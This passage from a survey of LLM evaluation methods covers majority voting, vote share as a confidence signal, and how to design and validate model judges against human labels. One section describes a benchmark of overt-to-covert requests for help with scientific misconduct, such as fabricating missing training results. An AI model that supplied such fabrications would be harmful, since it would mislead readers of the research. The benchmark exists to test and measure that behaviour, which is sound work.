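| Vote share | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Vote right | Llama-3-8B: questions | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 34% | 79 | 30% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 28% | 84 | 33% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 53% | 35 | 29% |

Qwen's answers were more accurate when the vote share was at least 0.75, but almost half of them were still wrong. Llama's answers were no more accurate at that level than when the share was below 0.5. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little correct knowledge for any signal to detect.

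### Truthfulness, forecasts and long documents

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on yes-or-no questions that no program can check by calculation. They took 25 samples per question from five open models. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy of any model at a temperature of 1 (four models for common sense):

| Questions | Number | Single sample right | Vote right |
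|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general facts) | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |
| Events after the models' training data ended | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |

On the forecasting questions, both methods did about as well as tossing a coin. Sampling can't add information about an event that the model's training data doesn't cover, and the samples may still agree. The confidence intervals are about ten points either way, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

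Humanity's Last Exam is a less fair test. Its makers screened out questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains why these models did much worse than guessing. The estimates are also rough because they are based on only 35 questions.

The most striking result is on common-sense questions, where GPT-OSS-120B was right in 65% of single samples but the majority vote was right on only 41% of questions. Both figures can be true only if the correct answer averaged at least 40% of the samples on the questions the vote got wrong. Most of those votes were close, so a team that checked the vote share would have had some warning.

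Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winning answer in only 2.9% of cases, so the added randomness produced little variety. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that more samples help when something outside the model can check the answers. They attribute the success of voting in mathematics to such checks, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the votes in the previous section used none. Voting can also work without a checker when the wrong answers differ from one another. The paper's data on competition maths fit this. On questions where the vote was wrong, the most common wrong answer made up 65–87% of wrong samples on MATH but only 20–63% on AIME.

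The paper acknowledges that using yes-or-no questions limits how far its results apply. It adds that search, tools, human feedback or a checker trained on labelled evidence could change the conclusion, since each brings in information the samples lack.

With long documents, samples can share an error because the model favors text in certain positions. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models on seven sets of documents averaging about 3,600 to 18,400 words. Combining eight samples gave a statistically significant improvement over a single greedy answer in only three of the 56 pairings of model and document set.

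Most of these results depend on GPT-4o, which chose the best of the eight samples for summaries and free-text answers, so its mistakes affected the outcome. Only the multiple-choice set used ordinary voting. No model improved significantly there, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 4 and 8 percentage points. The samples used a temperature of 1.0, which may have made each one worse than the greedy answer.

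Byerly and Khashabi found clearer evidence of shared errors in a separate experiment, in which they hid one relevant document among up to 29 others and asked the model which document contained the answer. When the relevant document came last of 30, all eight samples missed it nearly 60% of the time, so no vote could have found it in those cases. They did not test inputs longer than about 10,000 tokens in this experiment. They suggest splitting long inputs into shorter pieces before voting.

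### Where agreement is still useful

Vote share separates correct answers from wrong ones much better on some tasks than on GPQA. Althoubi measured how often a correct answer had a higher vote share than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the figure was 92% with reasoning on and 95% with it off. Over the other four sets, it was 81% with reasoning on and 87% with it off.

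Lucky guesses, which no selector can recognise, explain part of the difference. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's correct answers on GPQA were lucky, assuming that a model guesses evenly among the four options when it doesn't know the answer. Under that assumption, no signal taken from the model's own output could have scored above 73.5%, so the 60.5% that vote share achieved is closer to the best possible score than it appears.

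Voting can still raise accuracy, especially for models that are moderately accurate at a task. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models, with five samples each. Voting raised the two smallest models' accuracy from 58.7% to 62.6% and from 63.9% to 68.9%. The six larger models, which already scored 94–98%, gained less than two points.

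Ku concludes that the larger models' remaining errors usually recur in all five samples, so voting can't fix them. But voting fixed more errors than this suggests. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without introducing a new error. For DeepSeek-R1, it corrected 9 of about 30 and introduced 2. A gain of one or two points can therefore mean that voting corrected a large share of the errors.

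Agreement is most dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus took an average of 20 samples instead of 50 and did not increase errors. A similar rule in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* used 29–37% fewer samples than a fixed 64 and changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. These rules work even when agreement is a weak indicator of correctness, because they only have to predict which answer the full vote would choose.

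Using agreement to decide which model should answer is riskier. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions from the smaller models to gpt-4.1, which took more computation but was no more accurate. The system's accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 40% when mini answered every question.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that answers that more samples agreed on were more often correct, across 36 combinations of open reasoning models and question sets. They then trained a program to predict, from one answer, the chance that another sample would match it. Training needs only two samples per question and no labels, and afterwards the program can produce a confidence score from a single sample. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only how well the score predicts agreement. The difference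 between agreement and correctness is a separate source of error, which a team can't measure on its own questions without labels.

### A test on labelled questions

A team can check whether vote share predicts accuracy for its own model and questions by labelling a few hundred answers and tabulating accuracy by vote share. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, recommend this kind of check before relying on agreement in a new field. They measured how consistently GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions, mostly by changing the question, for example by rewording or translating it or shuffling its options. Answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 were wrong 5.8% of the time, and the rest were wrong 33.7% of the time. But the high-consistency group was so large that it contained 60% of all the errors.

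The team therefore needs to know both how accurate its high-agreement answers are and what share of the errors they contain. In this invented example, two models each answer 400 labelled questions 20 times. Both are right on 76% of questions, but only model A's vote share is a good guide:

| Vote share | Model A: questions | Model A: vote right | Model B: questions | Model B: vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
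| Below 0.5 | 80 | 28 (35%) | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 80 | 52 (65%) | 40 | 27 (68%) |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 80 | 68 (85%) | 60 | 46 (77%) |
| 1.0 | 160 | 156 (98%) | 280 | 220 (79%) |
| Total | 400 | 304 (76%) | 400 | 304 (76%) |

Suppose the team accepts every answer with a vote share of at least 0.8 and has people check the rest. With model A, people check 160 answers and find 80 of the 96 errors, whereas checking 160 at random would find about 38. Of the accepted answers, 93% are correct. With model B, people check 60 answers and find 22 errors, compared with about 14 at random. The other 74 errors are among the accepted answers, only 78% of which are correct. Raising the cut-off to a unanimous vote would barely help, because only 79% of the unanimous answers are correct.

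The labelled questions should resemble the ones the team will face, because a mixture of easy and hard questions can make vote share look more reliable than it is on the hard ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) sorts 200 tasks by how often four models succeeded at them. On the easy tasks, three of the models were more accurate when they behaved consistently. On the hard ones, 52 of 61 consistent results were counted as wrong. This is partly because hard tasks were defined as those the models usually failed, but a single table for all 200 tasks would hide the difference. A team with enough labels can make a separate table for each type of question.

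Error rates for rows with few questions are also uncertain. Model A's unanimous votes were wrong 4 times in 160, which is compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 6%. A row with no errors in 30 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. If the team uses the table to choose its cut-off, it should check the accuracy above that cut-off on labelled questions it has set aside, because the cut-off that looks best may do so partly by luck.

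## Setting up a model as judge

A judge model can check answers that a program can't compare to count votes. Whoever sets up the judge has to decide what to ask it, what to show it and what form its verdict should take, and each choice can change the verdicts.

In 2023, researchers began using GPT-4 to compare chatbots, and Zheng and colleagues then studied the method systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths, and had both people and models judge the answers. They described three forms of judging, which researchers still use: choosing between two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading an answer with a correct solution for reference.

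### What to ask

If the team has the correct answers, it can show them to the judge and ask whether each candidate answer matches, so the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it two answers to each in both orders. With an ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some such problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and put its solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

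Current models do well at grading answers when they are given the correct ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade a Gemini model's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the correct answers in the prompt. They varied the length of the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave 60 judge designs, and the verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure may be too high, because for 553 of the questions they assumed that the verdict was right if at least 90% of the designs agreed on it, so an error that nearly all the judges shared counted as correct.

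A judge can also check whether a given source supports a claim, which suits summaries and answers written from retrieved documents. A claim that the source never mentions counts as unsupported even if it is true, and a claim that passes the check may still be false because the source is wrong.

For open-ended text, the team can write a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and ask the judge whether the answer meets them. Writing the rubric makes the team define a good answer, but the verdicts then depend on how good that definition is.

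The remaining option is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. This requires no scale, and small differences are easier to detect side by side. But the better of two wrong answers still wins, so a team can't use preferences alone to decide which answers to delete. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments than scoring each answer. For twelve versions of a model, each question needs 66 comparisons but only 12 scores. In favor of comparisons, Zheng and colleagues argue that scores are likely to shift more than preferences when the judge model changes.

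### What to show the judge

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge model this reply three times without the passages, and it found no error. When they included the passages, it flagged the reply and pointed to the range.

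They made the same comparison with 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flagged and the share of supported claims that it left alone. Guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% when they saw only the claim, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they also saw the source. The most expensive judge did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it, despite costing at least ten times as much.

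The judge may not need the whole source. In a test on 166 answers written from retrieved passages, a judge that saw everything found 92.7% of the errors that human annotators had marked. It found 90.8% when it saw only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. With the shorter text it made slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer, up from 3.36, and so missed the target that the researchers had set in advance. Selecting sentences can also fail. When the researchers removed the nearest sentences and showed the judge the rest, false complaints nearly tripled. Leaving the true source among as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered recall (the share of errors found) by only 2 to 5 points, so a team that can use the longer prompt may do better to include everything.

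The 11% result comes from a single run with one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it depends on a small model that decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error. On a larger sample, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when a model did this matching, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a stricter rule based on quoted text. A judge without the source quotes so much of the answer that its quotes include most errors, even though it hasn't identified them. The balanced accuracy figures don't have this problem because they compare verdicts directly with human labels. They also show that a source sometimes helps little, raising balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents in another dataset.

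Giving a judge irrelevant passages in place of the source can be worse than giving it none. The judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer when it had another question's passages, 12.4 when it had no passages, and 7.5 when it had the right ones.

Giving the judge a correct answer can also mislead it if other correct answers exist. For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that the judge's balanced accuracy was 76.9% with the article and 61.8% with the article plus a good summary written by a person. The judge apparently treated sentences as errors if they were missing from the human summary, even when the article supported them. On questions with a single correct answer, by contrast, the reference answer alone worked better (91.9%) than the background text (85.2%).

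Teams also have to choose whether to show the judge the candidate's reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested this on factual questions, of which the candidate, Qwen3-8B, had answered 23% correctly. When the same model acted as judge, it accepted 58% of the answers without the reasoning and 88% with it. GPT-4o accepted 44% without the reasoning and 41% with it. Leaving the reasoning out is safer with a weaker judge, unless the team wants the reasoning itself checked.

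Leaving out necessary material does more harm when a system acts on the judge's comments. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models revised their answers after comments from a judge that had seen the answers but not the instructions they were meant to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise, without giving them any comments, raised it to 87%.

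### Yes or no, a score or a choice

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to count and to compare with human labels. Adding a third category reduces consistency somewhat, because judges that agree an answer fails can still disagree about how. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, collected nine model verdicts on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs. Two verdicts on the same pair matched 94.1% of the time when the options were "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and 92.3% when "contradicted" was a separate option. The third category may still be worth including because it shows whether a specification omits a requirement or conflicts with it.

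Scores carry more information, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models and twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the models' and the students' average scores, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 when the scores are identical), was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The scales ranked differently on some tasks, but with 25 items per task, such differences may be due to chance.

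Each model's scores for the same items also varied with the scale, even after Li and colleagues converted them all to the same range. The average correlation between a model's scores on different scales was 0.96 on moral questions but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the quality of an answer is more a matter of opinion. A team that changes the scale partway through a project therefore can't convert the old scores by simple arithmetic.

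Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors on fine scales (0–1 and 0–100) than on seven-point ones when models rated how positive or toxic a sentence was. They also found that −3 to 3 is a scale to avoid, since judges using it rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. The judges probably took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, compared repeated verdicts from five older models. Most were less consistent with yes-or-no answers or worded options such as "strongly agree" than with numbers. This may partly reflect the measure they used, which can treat a 7 and an 8 as close but counts a yes and a no as complete disagreement.

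If the judge chooses between two answers, the team has to decide whether to allow ties. Without ties, the judge must pick a winner even when the answers are identical, so its choice will depend on something other than quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases where the choice looks decisive even though the judge gives the two answers nearly the same score when it sees them separately.

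Ties can also account for much of the apparent disagreement between judging methods. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's direct choices between two answers with the choices implied by its separate scores. The two methods agreed in 70% of 1,138 comparisons when ties counted, but in 97% of the 662 comparisons where both picked a winner. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict, so the number of ties depended on their rules as well as on the answers.

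### Writing the rubric

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which parts of a scoring prompt matter. Their full prompt contained the task, the response, a reference answer worth 5 points, the criterion, and a description of each score from 1 to 5. They then removed parts of it and measured the correlation between the judge's average score over five samples and human scores:

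| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Without the criterion and descriptions | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Without any of these | 0.487 | 0.346 |

GPT-4o's scores were almost as repeatable with the barest prompt as with the full one, so a team that checked only repeatability would have missed that the barest prompt made the scores less valid. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five, so a team can skip describing the middle three.

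A more detailed prompt does not always make a model a better judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that adding representative examples and context increased judges' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's grading task, a longer prompt hardly changed accuracy but changed the kind of error. Wrong answers that the judges accepted made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, and the rest were correct answers that they rejected. Which prompt is better depends on which kind of error would do the team more harm.

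A team without human labels might try to improve a rubric by clarifying the clauses on which judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, also edited the rubrics, and it first split those for three datasets into 75 clauses. The judges then applied each clause to a development set, and Opus rewrote the 23 most disputed clauses, up to a limit for each rubric. It saw the items on which the judges had split and the judges' reasons, and a program added examples on which all the judges agreed, where there were any. The study used human labels only in the final evaluation.

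Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters and for ordered scores. The table shows how the edited rubrics compared with the originals, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
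| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR (dialogue) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset (Kendall's tau, a combined measure of precision and recall, and a rank correlation), so its rows can't be compared. Only the SummEval gain among judges met the threshold set in advance, which was a rise of at least 0.05 with an interval that excludes zero. The fall on HealthBench was not statistically significant after correction for the nine main tests.

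To check whether any edits would have had the same effect, Han and Kim had Opus rewrite 23 other clauses, chosen at random from those it had not edited. On SummEval, the random edits left agreement among the judges almost unchanged, so choosing the disputed clauses did matter. But on all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

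A likely explanation is that a disputed clause has several readings, and the rewrite settles on one without information about which the human raters had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Their results don't rule out a small benefit from the automatic method. On HealthBench, for instance, the edited clauses applied to only 15% of test items.

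### Reasoning before the verdict

A model generates its reply in order, so its reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes before the verdict. In Zheng and colleagues' maths test, telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures from 14 to 6 out of 20. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning also helped small models. On a multilingual set of judging tasks, versions of Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters averaged 84.5 with reasoning and 75.6 without it.

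Reasoning helps less when the prompt already contains what the judge needs. In Yamauchi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without when the prompt included a criterion and a reference answer. When both were missing, the correlation was 0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, whose judges always had the correct answer, found that switching from medium to low reasoning effort changed accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. A team with good reference answers can therefore probably avoid the cost of long reasoning, but a team whose judge has to work out the answer should use it.

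Asking the judge for evidence is a cheaper option. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and told the judge to cite a sentence for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to check claims about a bridge against a short history of it. This example combines several of the choices above. The team numbers the sentences in the history and asks the model whether they support each claim. The model writes out its reasoning before answering yes or no.

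| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the passage supports the claim. |
| Claim | A fire closed the bridge from 1951 to 1953. |
| Source passage | [1] The bridge opened in 1932. [2] A fire in 1951 closed two of its four lanes. [3] Both lanes reopened in 1953. |
| Rubric, line 1 | Supported: every part of the claim follows from the passage. |
| Rubric, line 2 | Unsupported: the passage contradicts or omits any part of the claim. |
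| Rubric, line 3 | Use only the passage, even if you know more about the subject. |
| Reply format | Give the sentence numbers, then a one-sentence reason, then the verdict, as JSON. |
| Raw reply | `{"evidence": [2], "reason": "The fire closed two of the four lanes, not the whole bridge.", "verdict": "unsupported"}` |
| Parsed verdict | unsupported |

JSON is a standard format for labelled fields that a program can read. The program checks that the reply has all three fields, that sentence 2 exists and that the verdict is one of the two permitted words. It then saves the verdict and the raw reply. The claim has the right cause and dates, so a judge that only looked for matching details might accept it.

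### Replies without a usable verdict

Sometimes the program can't find a verdict in a judge's reply. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests in 2023, up to 3.8% of the weaker judges' replies were in the wrong format. Han and Kim had only 27 unreadable replies out of 129,770 after at most one retry each.

Testing beforehand showed that Google's batch-processing service ignored one of the settings that specify the reply format. When a prompt asked for something that conflicted with the format, none of 20 replies followed the format with that setting, while all 20 did with another. Simple scores came through correctly with either setting, so the fault appeared only in more complex replies. In a separate trial, a 64-token limit cut off 9 of 90 replies because Claude Opus had used up the tokens on reasoning. A team should therefore test each judge with the exact format and limits it plans to use.

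When a retry fails, it is safest to record "no verdict" rather than a default answer, as in the debate experiment by Yang and colleagues. They recommend that researchers report how many replies the program could read, what it did with the others and how it handled ties. When comparing two judges, they used only items for which both gave a readable verdict.

A judge's refusal to assess a text also leaves the team without a verdict, but it should have its own label. A retry may not help, and if refusals are concentrated on sensitive subjects, leaving them out gives those subjects less weight in the total. The team can show how much the missing verdicts could matter by counting them all as acceptances and then all as rejections. If a judge accepts 760 of 1,000 answers, rejects 200 and gives no verdict on 40, it accepted 79.2% of those it judged. Had it judged them all, the figure would have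 been between 76% and 80%.

A reply can also be readable but contain the wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that the response failed the criterion, but marked it as met. Han and Kim say the explanation came before the verdict, but the reply they print has the verdict first. If the printed order is right, the explanation came too late to correct the verdict. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake but returned only a score, so no explanation revealed the error. Asking "Does the response ask for more information?" and having the program turn a "yes" into a fail would avoid the double negative.

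## How often judge models agree with people

A model judge can give a clear verdict on every item and still disagree with the people it replaces. How often this happens depends heavily on the task, and a team has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels to measure it.

### Validating a judge

To measure agreement, the team draws a random sample of the outputs that the judge will grade. People label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team runs the judge on the same sample with the model, prompt and settings it plans to use. If the team changes the prompt in response to the results, it needs a new labelled sample, because the new prompt may work better on the old sample than on other outputs.

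*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long tasks, compares its judge with people in a typical way. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers, 50 from each of six subsets, as correct or incorrect, and a third person settled disagreements. The judge, which saw a reference answer, matched the final labels 92.67% of the time. This figure is probably within three percentage points of the true rate, but an estimate for a single subset of 50 answers could easily be off by seven.

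An overall figure can also hide frequent errors on the less common label, so the team should report each label separately. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. In the earlier example of 200 answers, the judge's sensitivity was 91% (145 of 160) and its specificity was 63% (25 of 40). Because only 40 answers were incorrect, the true specificity could be anywhere between about 47% and 76%. A team that mainly wants to catch bad answers should therefore include enough of them in the sample. Correcting a total score for the judge's errors also requires both rates.

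A judge's accuracy can also vary between subgroups, such as languages, types of question and candidate models. A judge that is right 90% of the time overall may be right 97% of the time on one candidate model's answers and 83% of the time on another's.

### A comparison of 21 judges

For *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models in March and April 2026. They used three public benchmarks (sets of test items with known labels). MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons in which experts had preferred one of two answers or called a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs of answers on subjects such as maths and coding, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

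Every judge gave one verdict per item, and the researchers compared it with the human label. To measure repeatability, they had 17 of the judges assess the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times with the answers in both orders. They also tested all 21 on MT-Bench for bias towards an answer's position or length. They set the temperature to zero and turned off or restricted reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so some judges might do better on JudgeBench in ordinary use.

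On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues say that 85% agreement on this benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. But chance can't explain all of the difference, because they put chance agreement at about one third (there are three possible labels), and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.78.

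The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that the experts called a tie, which the 85% excludes but kappa appears to include. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge and the experts agreed on about 65% of all comparisons. This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023 when they included ties. When the experts picked a winner, the judges usually picked the same one, but they apparently did much worse at recognising ties.

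The judges' order also changed from one benchmark to another. The table gives kappas for seven of them, with their rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
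| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench. A team that chose it to check maths because of its MT-Bench result would have had one of the worst judges in the study.

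These shifts partly reflect the benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the kappas of the judges in 5th and 15th place differ by only 0.03, about the margin of error for a single kappa from 2,391 comparisons. The real margin is probably wider, because the comparisons come from just 80 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Strong judges are easier to separate from weak ones when each item has a correct answer than when the label records which of two answers an expert preferred.

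The order of the answers in a benchmark can determine how well a judge appears to agree with the labels. One standard way of loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picks the first answer agrees with the labels 100% of the time. Every judge also gets a kappa of 0, however good it is, because the label never varies and all agreement counts as chance. Norman and colleagues expected kappas near 0 for this reason, but the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 after they shuffled the answers.

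Position bias here is the distance between one half and the share of verdicts won by the answer in a given position, counted over both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, whose verdicts split roughly 69 to 31 between the two positions. Order can still affect verdicts when the figure is near zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of 0.020, yet 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Some of those changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, since this judge was also the least repeatable on MT-Bench.

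Differences in length had almost no effect on the verdicts of the 21 judges (the correlation was below 0.011 for each), although Norman and colleagues warn that they tested only one prompt and one measure.

Qwen3-8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an agreement between runs of 0.992 (Krippendorff's alpha), but it also had the most position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar but less extreme, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.004 but a lower repeatability of 0.958, so a team that only compared verdicts from repeated runs would have rated it below the other two.

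Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa as the main figure, swap the order of the answers, run the judge at least three times, and use two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Because the judges' results varied so much between benchmarks, a team also needs to test the judge on a sample of its own material.

### Preferences and clear rules

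People and judges agree much more often when a written rule decides the label. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether language models help with scientific misconduct. It has 270 scenarios, each with four versions of an improper request, from most overt to most covert, and one benign request. In one scenario, a researcher's training run has stopped five epochs (passes through the data) early. In the most overt version, the researcher asks whether they can calculate the missing results from the trend and put them in the table. In the benign version, they ask for an honest description of the unfinished run.

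Sixteen models produced 21,600 responses, and two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each response complied or refused. The judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the 20,548 responses for which both returned a usable verdict, a kappa of 0.942. Three people then labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, of which 997 were usable. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label of the three people at a kappa of 0.857, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.868. Pairs of these people agreed with each other at kappas between 0.852 and 0.894.

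These overall kappas look somewhat too high. They imply chance agreement of about 36%, which is too low for a choice between two labels used at similar rates. The researchers apparently counted the labels for benign requests ("helpful compliance" and "false refusal") as separate categories from those for improper ones, even though judges and people knew which kind of request they were labelling and so could not confuse the two sets. On the improper requests alone, GPT-5.5 agreed with people 88.7% of the time. Since the models refused about half of these requests, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

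The breakdown by type of request shows where the disagreement was:

| Request | GPT-5.5 and people: agreement | GPT-5.5 and people: kappa | Claude Opus 4.7 and people: kappa | Three people: kappa | Two judges: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Covert | 77.7% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
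| Benign | 99.0% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

(The column for three people uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

The covert requests were the hardest to label, probably because many asked for advice. Someone who asks how to write up an unfinished run "so it does not weaken the story" may get a reply that mixes honest suggestions with ways to hide the problem. The most covert requests instead asked for something specific, such as the missing row of a table, so it was easier to see whether the model had supplied it.

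On the covert requests, the two judges agreed with each other 92.4% of the time but with people only about 77% of the time. So on most of the responses where either judge disagreed with the human label, both judges must have given the same verdict. A team that compared the judges only with each other would have missed these disagreements with people.

Kappa depends on how common each label is, and the benign requests are an extreme case. The two judges agreed on 99.0% of them, the highest rate of the five types, but kappa was the lowest. Almost every label was "helpful compliance", so chance agreement was already about 94%, and a few disagreements lowered kappa a lot. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document search, recommends Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by skewed labels. Publishing the full table of counts also works, since readers can then compute any measure they want.

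### Single verdicts and rankings

Many teams use a judge to rank systems and don't need every verdict to be right. A judge can make many errors and still rank the systems correctly if the errors affect them all alike, as in the earlier example for Kendall's tau, but even a few errors that favour one system can make the ranking wrong.

Suppose systems A and B each give 1,000 answers, of which 700 of A's and 650 of B's are good. A judge's only mistakes are accepting 100 of B's bad answers. It is right on 95% of the 2,000 answers, but it accepts 750 of B's and 700 of A's, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

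Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank systems. They used 48 judges to rank 63 systems by their answers to 500 instructions. Forty of the judges were combinations of ten language models with four ways of asking for a verdict, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to give answers a numerical score. They compared the results with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website (now called Arena) where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

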